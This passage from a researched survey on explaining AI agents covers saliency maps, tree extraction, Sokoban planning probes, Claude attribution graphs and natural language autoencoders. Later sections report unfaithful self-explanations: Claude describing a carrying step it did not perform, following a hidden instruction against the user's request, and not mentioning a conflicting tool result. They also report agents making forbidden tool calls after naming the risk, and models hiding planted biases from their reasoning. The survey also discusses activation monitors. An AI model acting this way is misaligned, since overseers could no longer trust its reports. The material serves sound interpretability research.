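The last hypothesis was that enemies become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to spot nearby ones. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, Atrey and colleagues found no substantial correlation between an enemy's distance and its object saliency. One of the five enemies did show a weak correlation in the direction the hypothesis predicts (−0.275), but it shrank to −0.028 when the researchers moved that enemy nearer or farther away themselves.

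They conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them. Two agents playing two games are a small sample, but the survey shows how rarely anyone had tested such hypotheses. The impossibility proofs for feature attribution cover only some methods, so experiments like these are the main evidence about the rest.

### Maps that survive the loss of the weights

An easier test requires no hypothesis about the game. A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should change any explanation of its decisions. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrate this with the function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new explanation. They randomized the weights of image classifiers all at once, cumulatively from layer to layer, or in a single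 layer, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly assigned labels.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. The others produced very similar maps whether or not the network had learned anything. They outlined a handwritten zero even when the network had been trained on random labels. Such a map looks sensible because the zero is the only thing in the image.

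*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) bases an objection on that observation. Its experiments used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object each network had to name and looked clearly different from a random network's maps. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, passed the test as well as the plain gradient did. Failures may therefore be partly due to the test images. Passing shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, which is a weak requirement, but researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports its results for a new image classifier.

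Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied the test to agents trained on four Atari games. They compared five perturbation methods, using 1,000 states from each game. Maps from Noise Sensitivity, the blurring method that Atrey and colleagues also used, depended relatively little on the network's output layer. This is a serious weakness because the output layer turns the network's internal features into scores for particular actions. Maps from another method, LIME, had edges that stayed much the same after randomization, probably because LIME first cuts the screen into segments, which don't depend on the weights.

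Huber and colleagues also measured whether the brightest pixels influenced the decision. They started with a screen of black or random pixels and uncovered the original 84 pixels at a time, beginning with the most salient. If the saliency map is right, the score of the agent's original action should recover quickly. They used two versions of this measure because a Q-value reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is. Suppose an agent values moving left at 50 and moving right at 49, and some pixels add 10 to both. Those pixels raise both values without affecting the choice. The saliency methods performed considerably differently on the two measures, so a method that explains well why an agent rates its position highly may be poor at explaining why it turned left.

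Perturbation methods also have settings, such as patch size. Huber and colleagues point out that researchers often adjust these by hand until the maps look reasonable. This selects for plausible maps, whether or not they are faithful.

### Saliency as a measurement

More recent work totals saliency by object and checks the results against behaviour. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, computed the share of saliency that fell on the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score as agents learned Breakout. By the end of training, bricks received about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with DQN or QR-DQN, and about 20% in agents trained with A2C or PPO. These shares suggest that changing the bricks should hurt the DQN and QR-DQN agents more.

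When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the other agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score and the wall above the bricks, which both received little saliency, had no measurable effect on any agent. Three other saliency methods also showed the heavy reliance on bricks. In a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward, that ball still received some saliency, and agents still played it in some trials.

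This is much stronger evidence than a saliency map alone because the prediction could have failed. But it concerns groups of agents and whole objects, and doesn't explain why an agent moved left in a given frame. The A2C and PPO agents may also have used the bricks' positions, which recolouring doesn't change. Beylier and colleagues write that saliency shares can't establish whether a policy uses a feature, so they also test the agents' behaviour.

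### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong is a table-tennis game with two paddles and a ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that agents can play it well while largely ignoring the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues built agents called SCoBots, which choose an action in stages. An object detector lists the objects on the screen and their positions, fixed functions compute relations such as distances, and a decision tree uses these to pick the action. The tree is the deployed model, so its path faithfully shows how the listed objects led to the move. In one Pong state, the path tested the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and made almost no use of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues then found that the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay, and that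 the two heights have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide.

That explained the SCoBots, but conventional networks trained on pixels might have worked differently. To find out, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play. But hiding the opponent also makes the screen unfamiliar, which might confuse a network by itself. Another version avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but stopping it after it returns the ball. Delfosse and colleagues consider the two results together strong grounds for doubting the saliency maps.

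Those maps had highlighted the player's paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle, the three things a sensible player would watch. They weren't exactly wrong, but a map can't show which highlighted object steers the agent and which hardly matters. The problem wasn't visible in the scores either. On a scale from −21 to 21, the pixel networks averaged 16.4 and the SCoBots 17.2. As long as the opponent follows the ball, an agent that tracks either the ball or the opponent's paddle will win.

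The claims that Atrey and colleagues collected include two from an earlier study of a Pong agent, both presented without an experiment. The first was that the agent attended to little besides its own paddle, "not even the ball", and the second was that it had overfitted to its particular opponent.

Delfosse and colleagues fixed the SCoBots by deleting the opponent from the list of objects the agents could use. The new agents played well whether or not the opponent was visible. A pixel network has no such list, so an engineer would have to change its training instead.

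### How VIPER extracts a tree

The SCoBots' trees come from VIPER, the extraction method of Bastani and colleagues. It turns a trained network into a decision tree in a loop:

1. Let the network play, and record each state with the action it chose.
2. Fit a decision tree to a weighted sample of the records.
3. Let the tree play. In every state it reaches, record what the network would have done.
4. Add these records to the old ones and return to step 2.
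5. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best in tests.

The third step matters because the tree makes mistakes that can lead to states the network would never have entered. A tree trained only on the network's games would have no examples of how to recover.

The weights in step 2 direct the tree's limited size to the states where a wrong action costs most:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

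$V(s)$ is the network's estimate of the reward from state $s$ if it acts as usual, and the second term is its estimate for the worst available action. Suppose the delivery robot is on an empty pavement, where going is worth 10 and stopping is worth 9, so the weight is 1. If a van is approaching, stopping is worth 10 and going is worth −90, so the weight is 100, and a record of this state is 100 times as likely to enter the sample as a record of the empty pavement.

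In Atari Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that achieved the perfect score of 21. An older method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that optimizing the tree directly can give a better trade-off between size and performance than VIPER does.

The Pong tree also shows how a surrogate can hide a reason for a network's decisions. The tree's inputs described the ball and the player's own paddle but left out the opponent's paddle, while the network it imitated received the whole screen. If that network relied on the opponent's paddle, as the networks Delfosse and colleagues tested did, the tree could not have shown this. It would still have matched the network's perfect score, but its explanations would have cited the ball instead.

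### What 95% agreement amounts to

A fidelity of 95% sounds high, but an episode may contain hundreds of decisions. If a tree agrees with the network with probability $p$ at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it agrees throughout $n$ steps is $p^n$. Over 200 steps,

$$0.95^{200} \approx 0.00004 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

A tree with 95% fidelity would describe every action correctly in about one of every 28,000 episodes, and a tree with 99% fidelity would do so in about one of every seven. A tree would need about 99.65% fidelity to have an even chance of describing every action in an episode correctly.

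Real steps are not independent, because successive frames of a game look alike. A tree that is wrong in one frame will probably be wrong in the next, so disagreements cluster and more episodes have none. In an extreme case, a tree could be right at every step of 95% of the episodes and wrong at every step of the rest. Its fidelity would still be 95%, but its chance of describing a whole episode correctly would be 95%, instead of the 0.004% for independent steps. If every episode contained exactly ten disagreements, fidelity would again be 95%, but that chance would be zero. We can't tell from average fidelity alone which case is closer to the truth.

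Fidelity also doesn't measure whether the disagreements fall in states that matter. If a child runs in front of the delivery robot in one state out of 1,000, a tree that is wrong about every such state can still have a fidelity of 99.9%. People are most likely to ask for an explanation of those states. VIPER's weights help, but they come from the network's estimates, so VIPER won't give a dangerous situation extra weight if the network hasn't learned that it's dangerous.

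Bastani and colleagues prove that fidelity can rank a worse policy above a better one. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of squares. The network walks left and, one square before the end, turns down to collect a prize. In a 30-step version, that prize is worth 30, and another at the far right is worth between 29 and 30. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the network in only one state, so its fidelity by their measure is about 97%, but it walks past the prize and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right has a fidelity of about 3% and earns more than 29.

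### Describing the network or replacing it

The same gap appears in trained systems. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, extracted simpler models from networks that fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. They also proposed a method of their own, FIPE, which rewards the simpler model for agreeing with the network. In battles with eight soldiers, they measured how often each model chose the network's action and how often it won when it took control:

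| Extracted model | Agreement with the network | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Tree from VIPER | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| Tree from the older method without weights | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Tree from FIPE | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| Nearest-neighbour model from FIPE | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| Support vector machine from FIPE | 76.9% | 78.8% |

The five models agree with the network about equally often, but as controllers they range from very poor to quite good. VIPER's tree did much better in battles with three soldiers. It won 77.8% of them, even though it agreed with the network less often there (66% of decisions).

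Agreement with the network is the measure to use if a model only describes the network, or win rate if the model takes control. In the larger battles, all five models would get the network's action wrong about once in every four or five decisions. The support vector machine controls the soldiers best, but it lacks the short chain of tests that makes a decision tree readable.

The performance lost by switching to a tree varies widely. On a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree earned 4,014 points against the network's 4,189, about 4% fewer, but it had 9,757 nodes. Delfosse and colleagues report that their trees did at least as well as pixel networks on nine Atari games. That comparison favours the trees, which received nearly perfect object positions from the game's memory and hints from people about which objects to ignore. The trees also depended on being given relations such as distances,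 which a tree that tests one number at a time can't easily work out. Without these relations, the trees did worse on six of the nine games, while networks given the same objects did noticeably worse on only one. Replacement can also improve performance, as with the power-grid tree that outlasted its network.

A policy that replaces a neural network must be tested from scratch, because it can have faults that the network lacks. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, and it played perfectly in trials. A logic solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. The network did not fail from that position. The researchers added one node to the tree, and the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses.

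Zhang and colleagues, who have a language model put a surrogate tree's path into words, knew the right answers because their agents followed hand-written strategies. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, an engineer robot moving east might be exploring rooms or heading for rubble. When the robot was exploring but its action fitted either strategy, explanations based on the tree named the right strategy in 90% of states, while explanations based on a list of past states and actions never did. But the tree-based explanations named the robot's immediate goal correctly in only 35% of these states. Each sample had only 20 states, and a hand-written strategy is probably easier for a tree to imitate than a neural network is.

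### Searching for the smallest change that flips an action

Some newer methods query the policy directly. STACHE, Elashkin and Grumberg's exact search, requires a state made up of separate variables. In their taxi game, these are the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. Moving the taxi by one square counts as a change of 1, and so does switching the passenger's location or the destination to any other place.

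The search starts from the state being explained and runs the policy on every state one change away. If the action stays the same, the program adds that state to a *robustness region* and goes on to its neighbours. If the action differs, it records the state as part of the boundary and doesn't search beyond it. The search always finds the smallest change that alters the action. Every earlier state on a shortest path to the nearest state with a different action is closer to the start, so the policy must still choose the original action there, and the search will continue through it.

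In one state, the taxi was at the passenger's location and the trained agent picked the passenger up. The region contained only three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi by a square or putting the passenger elsewhere changed the action. So the agent picked up the passenger because the taxi was in the same place, whatever the destination. In another state, the trained agent drove south towards the passenger, and the region had 125 states. A half-trained agent drove the wrong way in the same state, and any single change to the state altered its action.

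The regions can also expose weak spots in an agent that usually does well. In a small navigation game, an agent moved forward in two places. One choice held across 16 states, but the other held across only two, so almost any change would have made the agent turn instead.

These results are exactly true of the policy, but only for the variables the engineer chose. The changed states may also be unreachable for the agent. The search takes longer as the region grows, although a shortened version stops once it finds the nearest changes. The method would be of little use on raw camera images, where the smallest change might be a slight shift in a few pixels that means nothing to a person.

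### Testing an explanation claim by claim

Language models can now run explanation tools and write up the results for people without technical training, but they may present unreliable output with confidence. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* addresses this risk with FAX, a method that treats the first draft of an explanation as a set of hypotheses.

For example, the draft might say that an agent in a survival game made a stone pickaxe because it wanted to gather iron. FAX extracts this claim from the draft and checks where it came from. If the source was a noisy attribution method or the language model's general knowledge, FAX plans up to three tests. It might remove the iron from the game state and run the policy again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX marks the claim as refuted and drops or rewrites it in the final version. If the action changes as expected under the claim, FAX keeps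 the claim. When a test is invalid or unclear, FAX leaves the claim out or includes it with a warning.

The paper also introduces CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, which has 41 questions about three policies trained for the same game. One policy seeks diamonds, another hoards items, and a third avoids attacking monsters. General knowledge of the game isn't enough to explain their actions, since two of the policies can take the same action in the same state for different reasons. To score an explanation, the benchmark has a language model use it to write five predictions of what the policy will do in edited states. It then runs the policy in those states and counts how many predictions are correct.

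FAX scored 0.46, against 0.20 for the best competing method, a dashboard that displays the output of several explanation tools. The same system without the tests scored 0.17. A version that asked the language model to reconsider its draft, still without tests, scored 0.18. All these language-model versions scored at least 0.96 for fluency, so fluency did not indicate which explanations were faithful. The study had no human participants, so it did not test whether people notice the difference.

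A score of 0.46 still means more than half the predictions were wrong. The score also isn't the share of true statements in an explanation, because the predictions depend on what each explanation claims, and simple claims are easier to get right. The benchmark somewhat favours FAX because both edit states and run the policy, FAX to improve its explanations and the benchmark to score them.

A companion experiment shows that such scores can easily mislead. On three standard datasets, including COMPAS, a language model with no access to the classifier scored 0.74 for faithfulness, better than FAX's 0.70. Random guessing would score 0.5. The language model could guess how a typical classifier would behave. When the researchers retrained each classifier without its most important input, the language model's score on COMPAS fell from 0.78 to 0.54, while FAX's average hardly changed.

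FAX used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 for the version without tests. The paper also notes that it lacks a control explainer that runs the policy just as many times without aiming the runs at particular claims. Some of the improvement may come simply from seeing more of what the policy does.

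## Experiments that intervene inside the network

A neural network computes layers of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, between its input and its output. Researchers can record these numbers and also change them while the network runs. They do both to look for the reasoning behind a decision, which tests of inputs and outputs alone can't reveal.

### Reading activations and changing them

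Suppose engineers want to know whether the network robot responds to the traffic light. They record its activations at thousands of crossings, label each record "red" or "green", and train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the label. A linear probe multiplies each activation in $h$ by a learned weight in $p$ and adds up the results, giving a score for "red" of $p \cdot h$. The probe has to be simple because a powerful classifier might compute the colour from details that the network never combines.

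If the probe is right at 97% of new crossings, the activations contain information about the light, but the robot may not use it. The colour is in the camera image, so it may remain detectable through several layers even if only vans make the robot stop.

To find out, the engineers have to edit the activations. At an empty crossing with a green light, they can push the activations towards "red" and see whether the robot stops. The smallest edit that raises the probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$ gives

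$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h)$$

If the robot stops, the edited activations affect its decision, but the light may still not be the reason. Red lights and vans often occurred together in the training data, so the probe may respond partly to vans. A large edit can also produce activations that never occur in normal use, and the robot may stop only because the edit disrupted the network. Researchers therefore compare their edits with random ones of similar size and check whether the behaviour changes in the way they predicted.

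### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Several studies examine a type of network called DRC, which learns the game by trial and error, without a built-in planner or model of the rules. Its activations form grids, called *channels*, that match the layout of the board. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and the network updates every layer three times before each move.

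In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or that this would never happen. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board, so the network had already computed much of what is needed to predict its own moves.

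When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the first route ran into an obstacle and a longer one replaced it. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the decoded plan came closer to what the agent eventually did.

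They then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They edited the activations to mark the short route "never" and to point the agent or box towards the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Edits to the agent's own path succeeded 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer, and edits to a box's path 56% to 81%. Random edits succeeded 4% to 34% of the time, and their results varied widely, so disturbing the network at all sometimes makes the agent take the long route. The targeted edits still did much better, especially in the last layer, where box edits succeeded 81% of the time and random edits 4%.

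In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested another DRC network on harder, standard levels. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, but their edits had mixed success. In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 stored parts of routes. For example, a "box right" channel is strongly active at squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

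The table compares the two ways of editing the plan. An edit counts as successful if it could make the agent or box take at least one alternative direction. F1 is an accuracy score out of 100 that penalizes both missed and false predictions.

| Part of the plan | Probe's F1 score | Successful edits using the probe | Successful edits to channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where boxes will move | 86.4 | 82.5% | 86.3% |
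| Where the agent will move | 72.3 | 20.7% | 53.2% |

The bottom row shows that a probe can predict the agent's movements fairly well even when edits based on it seldom change them. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the probes gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. They also point out that the agent-movement channels affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box. This may be partly why the edits by Bush and colleagues worked so well, since the agent in those levels had to walk some way before it reached any boxes.

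Another test erased what the channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

### How the network chooses a route

The network's weights show how it builds these plans. Some weights activate squares next to the boxes and targets, and others extend each route one square at a time. When a route hits a wall, a negative value travels back along the route and erases it, which lets an alternative grow. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. This later analysis differs considerably from the 2024 study, which found no sign that the network held several plans at once.

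To test the erasing mechanism, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values positive. This stopped the erasure in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves and 48.9% in channels for imminent moves. In one level, the edited network planned a route through a wall.

Knowing the mechanism can correct a wrong explanation that fits the agent's behaviour. The network favours the route that connects first. In normal play this is usually the shortest route, so an observer might conclude that the network compares lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues set up the activations so that a 13-step route and a 7-step route each needed two more squares to connect, and the network chose the longer one. When the long route needed three more squares and the short one two, it chose the short one.

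The agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, as if it were lost. The 2024 study found that its plan changes 60% faster while it circles than at other times. Circling gives the network time to improve the plan before the agent makes a push it can't undo.

The decoded routes are evidence against the claim by Yau and colleagues that no post hoc method can recover an agent's intended outcome. But much of the network remains unexplained. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the channels, and they don't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle sometimes alters the plan for no apparent reason. The network is also small, with 1.29 million parameters, and plays only one game.

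### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found a more limited form of planning in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. The study examined the part of the program that proposes moves without a separate search. Changing that part's activations had unusually large effects at squares involved in later moves of the best line. In positions with a single best line, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

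Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about alternative lines, but that this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) found that learned preferences can override the look-ahead. An explanation that attributes a particular move to look-ahead therefore has to show that the look-ahead determined that move, not just that the network contains the mechanism.

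### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers can't inspect a large language model channel by channel, partly because many of its neurons seem to have several unrelated functions. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku through a *replacement model*, which approximates parts of the original with 30 million *features*. Many features correspond to recognizable concepts, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. The method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, produces an *attribution graph* of how the features influence one another on a given prompt. The replacement model is a kind of surrogate, so the graph is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers test it by changing the features in Claude itself.

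One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, along with a shortcut that skips Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step did affect the answer.

They used the same method to study how Claude completes "36+59=". They found two paths running in parallel:

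- One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 57 lead to features for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60", and then to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, and then to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Together the two results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

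The researchers then asked Claude for the sum in one word, and it answered "95". When they asked how it got that, it said that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. They traced the "95" in this conversation and found the same features as before.

Claude's explanation describes a correct way to add the numbers, and few readers would doubt it. Part of it matches the computation, since the last-digit path combines 6 and 9. But the graph contains no carrying step. The tens digit comes from the estimate of the answer's size, which the explanation doesn't mention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to do arithmetic by a different process. If so, there is no reason to expect its explanations to match its computation.

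An intervention supports the last-digit path. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active when Claude predicts the year of a journal article from the volume number, 36, because the year before the journal's first volume ends in 9. Replacing it with a feature for adding numbers ending in 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9.

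The evidence that Claude does not carry is weaker. Lindsey and colleagues get satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then the graphs capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They could have missed a carrying path, although the paths they found are enough to produce the answer without one.

The same tools can also support a model's explanation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its features included the intermediate step it had described, the square root of 64. When it claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, the researchers found no sign that it had. The second result is less certain, because the method captures only part of the computation and can easily miss a step.

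### Several mechanisms that pass the same tests

The main objection to this research is that several explanations may fit one network equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple yes/no functions, keeping the networks small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. They found that different parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that a single part could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also pass the same intervention tests, and one algorithm could match different sets of activations.

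Suppose the delivery robot's network contains two groups of neurons, and either group alone would make the robot stop for a van. One engineer isolates the first group, shows that it reproduces every stop, and describes how it works. Another does the same with the second group. Both descriptions pass the test, but neither fully explains why the robot stopped.

One response is to require an explanation to pass several kinds of test, as in a framework that Méloux and colleagues refer to. The Sokoban account does fairly well by that standard. The channels predict the agent's moves, edits to them change those moves, and the weights show how routes grow. The account also helped Taufeeque and colleagues fix a failure in oversized levels, where the routes faded before they connected. Strengthening the weights that maintain the routes let a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level.

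Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that an analysis of weights applies to every input, whereas an attribution graph is valid only for its own prompt. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four more networks, each trained from a different random start, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke of one training run. This doesn't fully address the problem Méloux and colleagues raised, that a *single* network can have several explanations.

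For some purposes, an engineer doesn't need to know which explanation is right. If every candidate explanation predicts that raising the "box right" activations makes the agent push right, the engineer can rely on that prediction. But reporting the steps behind a decision requires choosing between the candidates. Symbolic agents largely avoid this problem because their programs specify the steps.

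### Turning activations into text

Tracing these mechanisms by hand is slow. Anthropic reports that understanding one of its graphs takes a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Researchers have therefore trained language models to describe activations directly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one type, the *activation oracle*, which is trained on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction contained.

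*Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) don't need known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The *verbalizer* turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$, and the *reconstructor* tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the average error

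$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - AR(z)\|^2$$

where $AR(z)$ is the reconstruction. The texts in their tests preserved enough information to account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Nothing in the formula rewards a text for being true, or even readable. To keep the texts readable, the researchers first train both models on ordinary summaries, and then penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far.

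In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. A log would show the tool's result and Claude's answer, but not where 491 came from. The NLA's texts suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for an answer ending in 91 were already active while Claude read the problem.

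Researchers can also test the NLA's text by editing it. In another experiment, Claude was given a hidden instruction that rewarded even numbers, and it usually gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activations. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than after random edits. This is good evidence that the text had captured something that influenced the choice. A similar edit to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time. That result is also weaker evidence, because the edited text contained the word "mouse" and may just have made that word more likely.

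NLA explanations also contain false claims about the text the model has just processed. The rate of false claims is substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about broad themes are more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recur over several neighbouring words are more reliable than those that don't. Researchers can check these claims against the original text, but they have no such record for checking claims about the model's reasoning.

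Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue against using reconstruction as the test of success, because a text can identify an activation but describe it wrongly. Similarly, "the house with the red door" may lead a visitor to the right house even if its door is brown, provided all the other doors are white. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, on average, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

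Later studies test the claims more directly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses artificial stories and marketplaces whose contents are known exactly, and judges each claim separately. It checks whether a claim is true of the activation, but not whether it describes what the model computes next. Even an explanation with a perfect score could therefore, like a probe, identify information that is present but does not affect the decision. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) separates two other questions: whether an explanation supports correct predictions when the original text is hidden, and whether the original text supports the explanation's claims.

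Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs could reveal knowledge a model hadn't stated and detect when a hint had misled it or when it had fabricated something without saying so. Their improved versions, which can use activations from several layers and positions, scored better and made fewer false claims. All scores rose early in training, but some could fall with longer training. This fits Šekrst and Geld's objection, since training for reconstruction doesn't reliably produce the most useful explanations.

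Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but by December 2026 it was focusing more on research likely to help safety work within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

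Other researchers are more hopeful about interpreting the network's own components. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that individual neurons in language models are easier to describe and predict than researchers had assumed. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that editing a model's behaviour through selected neurons works about as well as trained methods. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

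## Tests of the reasoning that agents put into words

Translating activations into text requires access to the network, and the translations contain errors. Language-model agents also write text of their own as they work, and anyone can read it. Suppose an airline's booking agent moves a passenger from a morning flight to an evening one. The airline may then have three records of the decision:

- The reasoning that the agent wrote before it acted: the fare allows a free change and the noon flight is full, so the 18:05 is the best choice.
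- A log of its tool calls, which are commands to other programs. One entry gives the time, the command to change the booking, the new flight number and the reply "ok".
- An explanation that the agent wrote the next day, when the passenger complained and a manager asked why it had chosen the evening flight.

The reasoning came before the action, so it could have helped produce the action. A tester can check this by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the action changes. The next day's explanation came too late to influence the action, so a tester has to find out what did influence it and check whether the explanation mentions it. Claude's account of carrying the 1 failed this second kind of test. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) call the property tested in the reasoning *causal faithfulness* and the one tested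 in the explanation *explanatory faithfulness*.

### What a tool-call log records

A tool-call log resembles the execution trace of a symbolic agent but lacks the conditions and rules. The airline's log shows that the agent looked up the noon flight and then booked the 18:05, but not that it did so *because* the noon flight was full.

The log is still the best check on what an agent claims to have done. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, recommend linking each stated intention to the command, tool output and state change that followed, so that discrepancies become visible. They had a language model read the records of agents on two benchmarks, one about airline bookings, and mark faults such as misusing a tool or losing track of the current state. They did not tell the model which runs had succeeded. Losing track of the state was 2.7 times more common in failed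 runs. A result like this shows an engineer where a run went wrong, but not why the agent lost track of the state.

A log can be wrong even as a record of actions. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that a tool's reply may be missing, late or inconsistent with the system's actual state. If the airline's system changes the booking but the reply gets lost, it will look from the log as if nothing happened.

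Researchers can find some unfaithful reasoning without an experiment by comparing it with the log of the agent's actions. *Mind the GAP* (2026) looks for runs in which an agent names a risk in its reasoning and then makes the forbidden tool call anyway. Such comparisons cannot detect reasoning that matches the action but did not influence it.

### Planted hints

The early experiments used exam questions. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biases to the prompt, such as a note that an expert favoured a certain answer. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that the models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their written reasoning never mentioned it.

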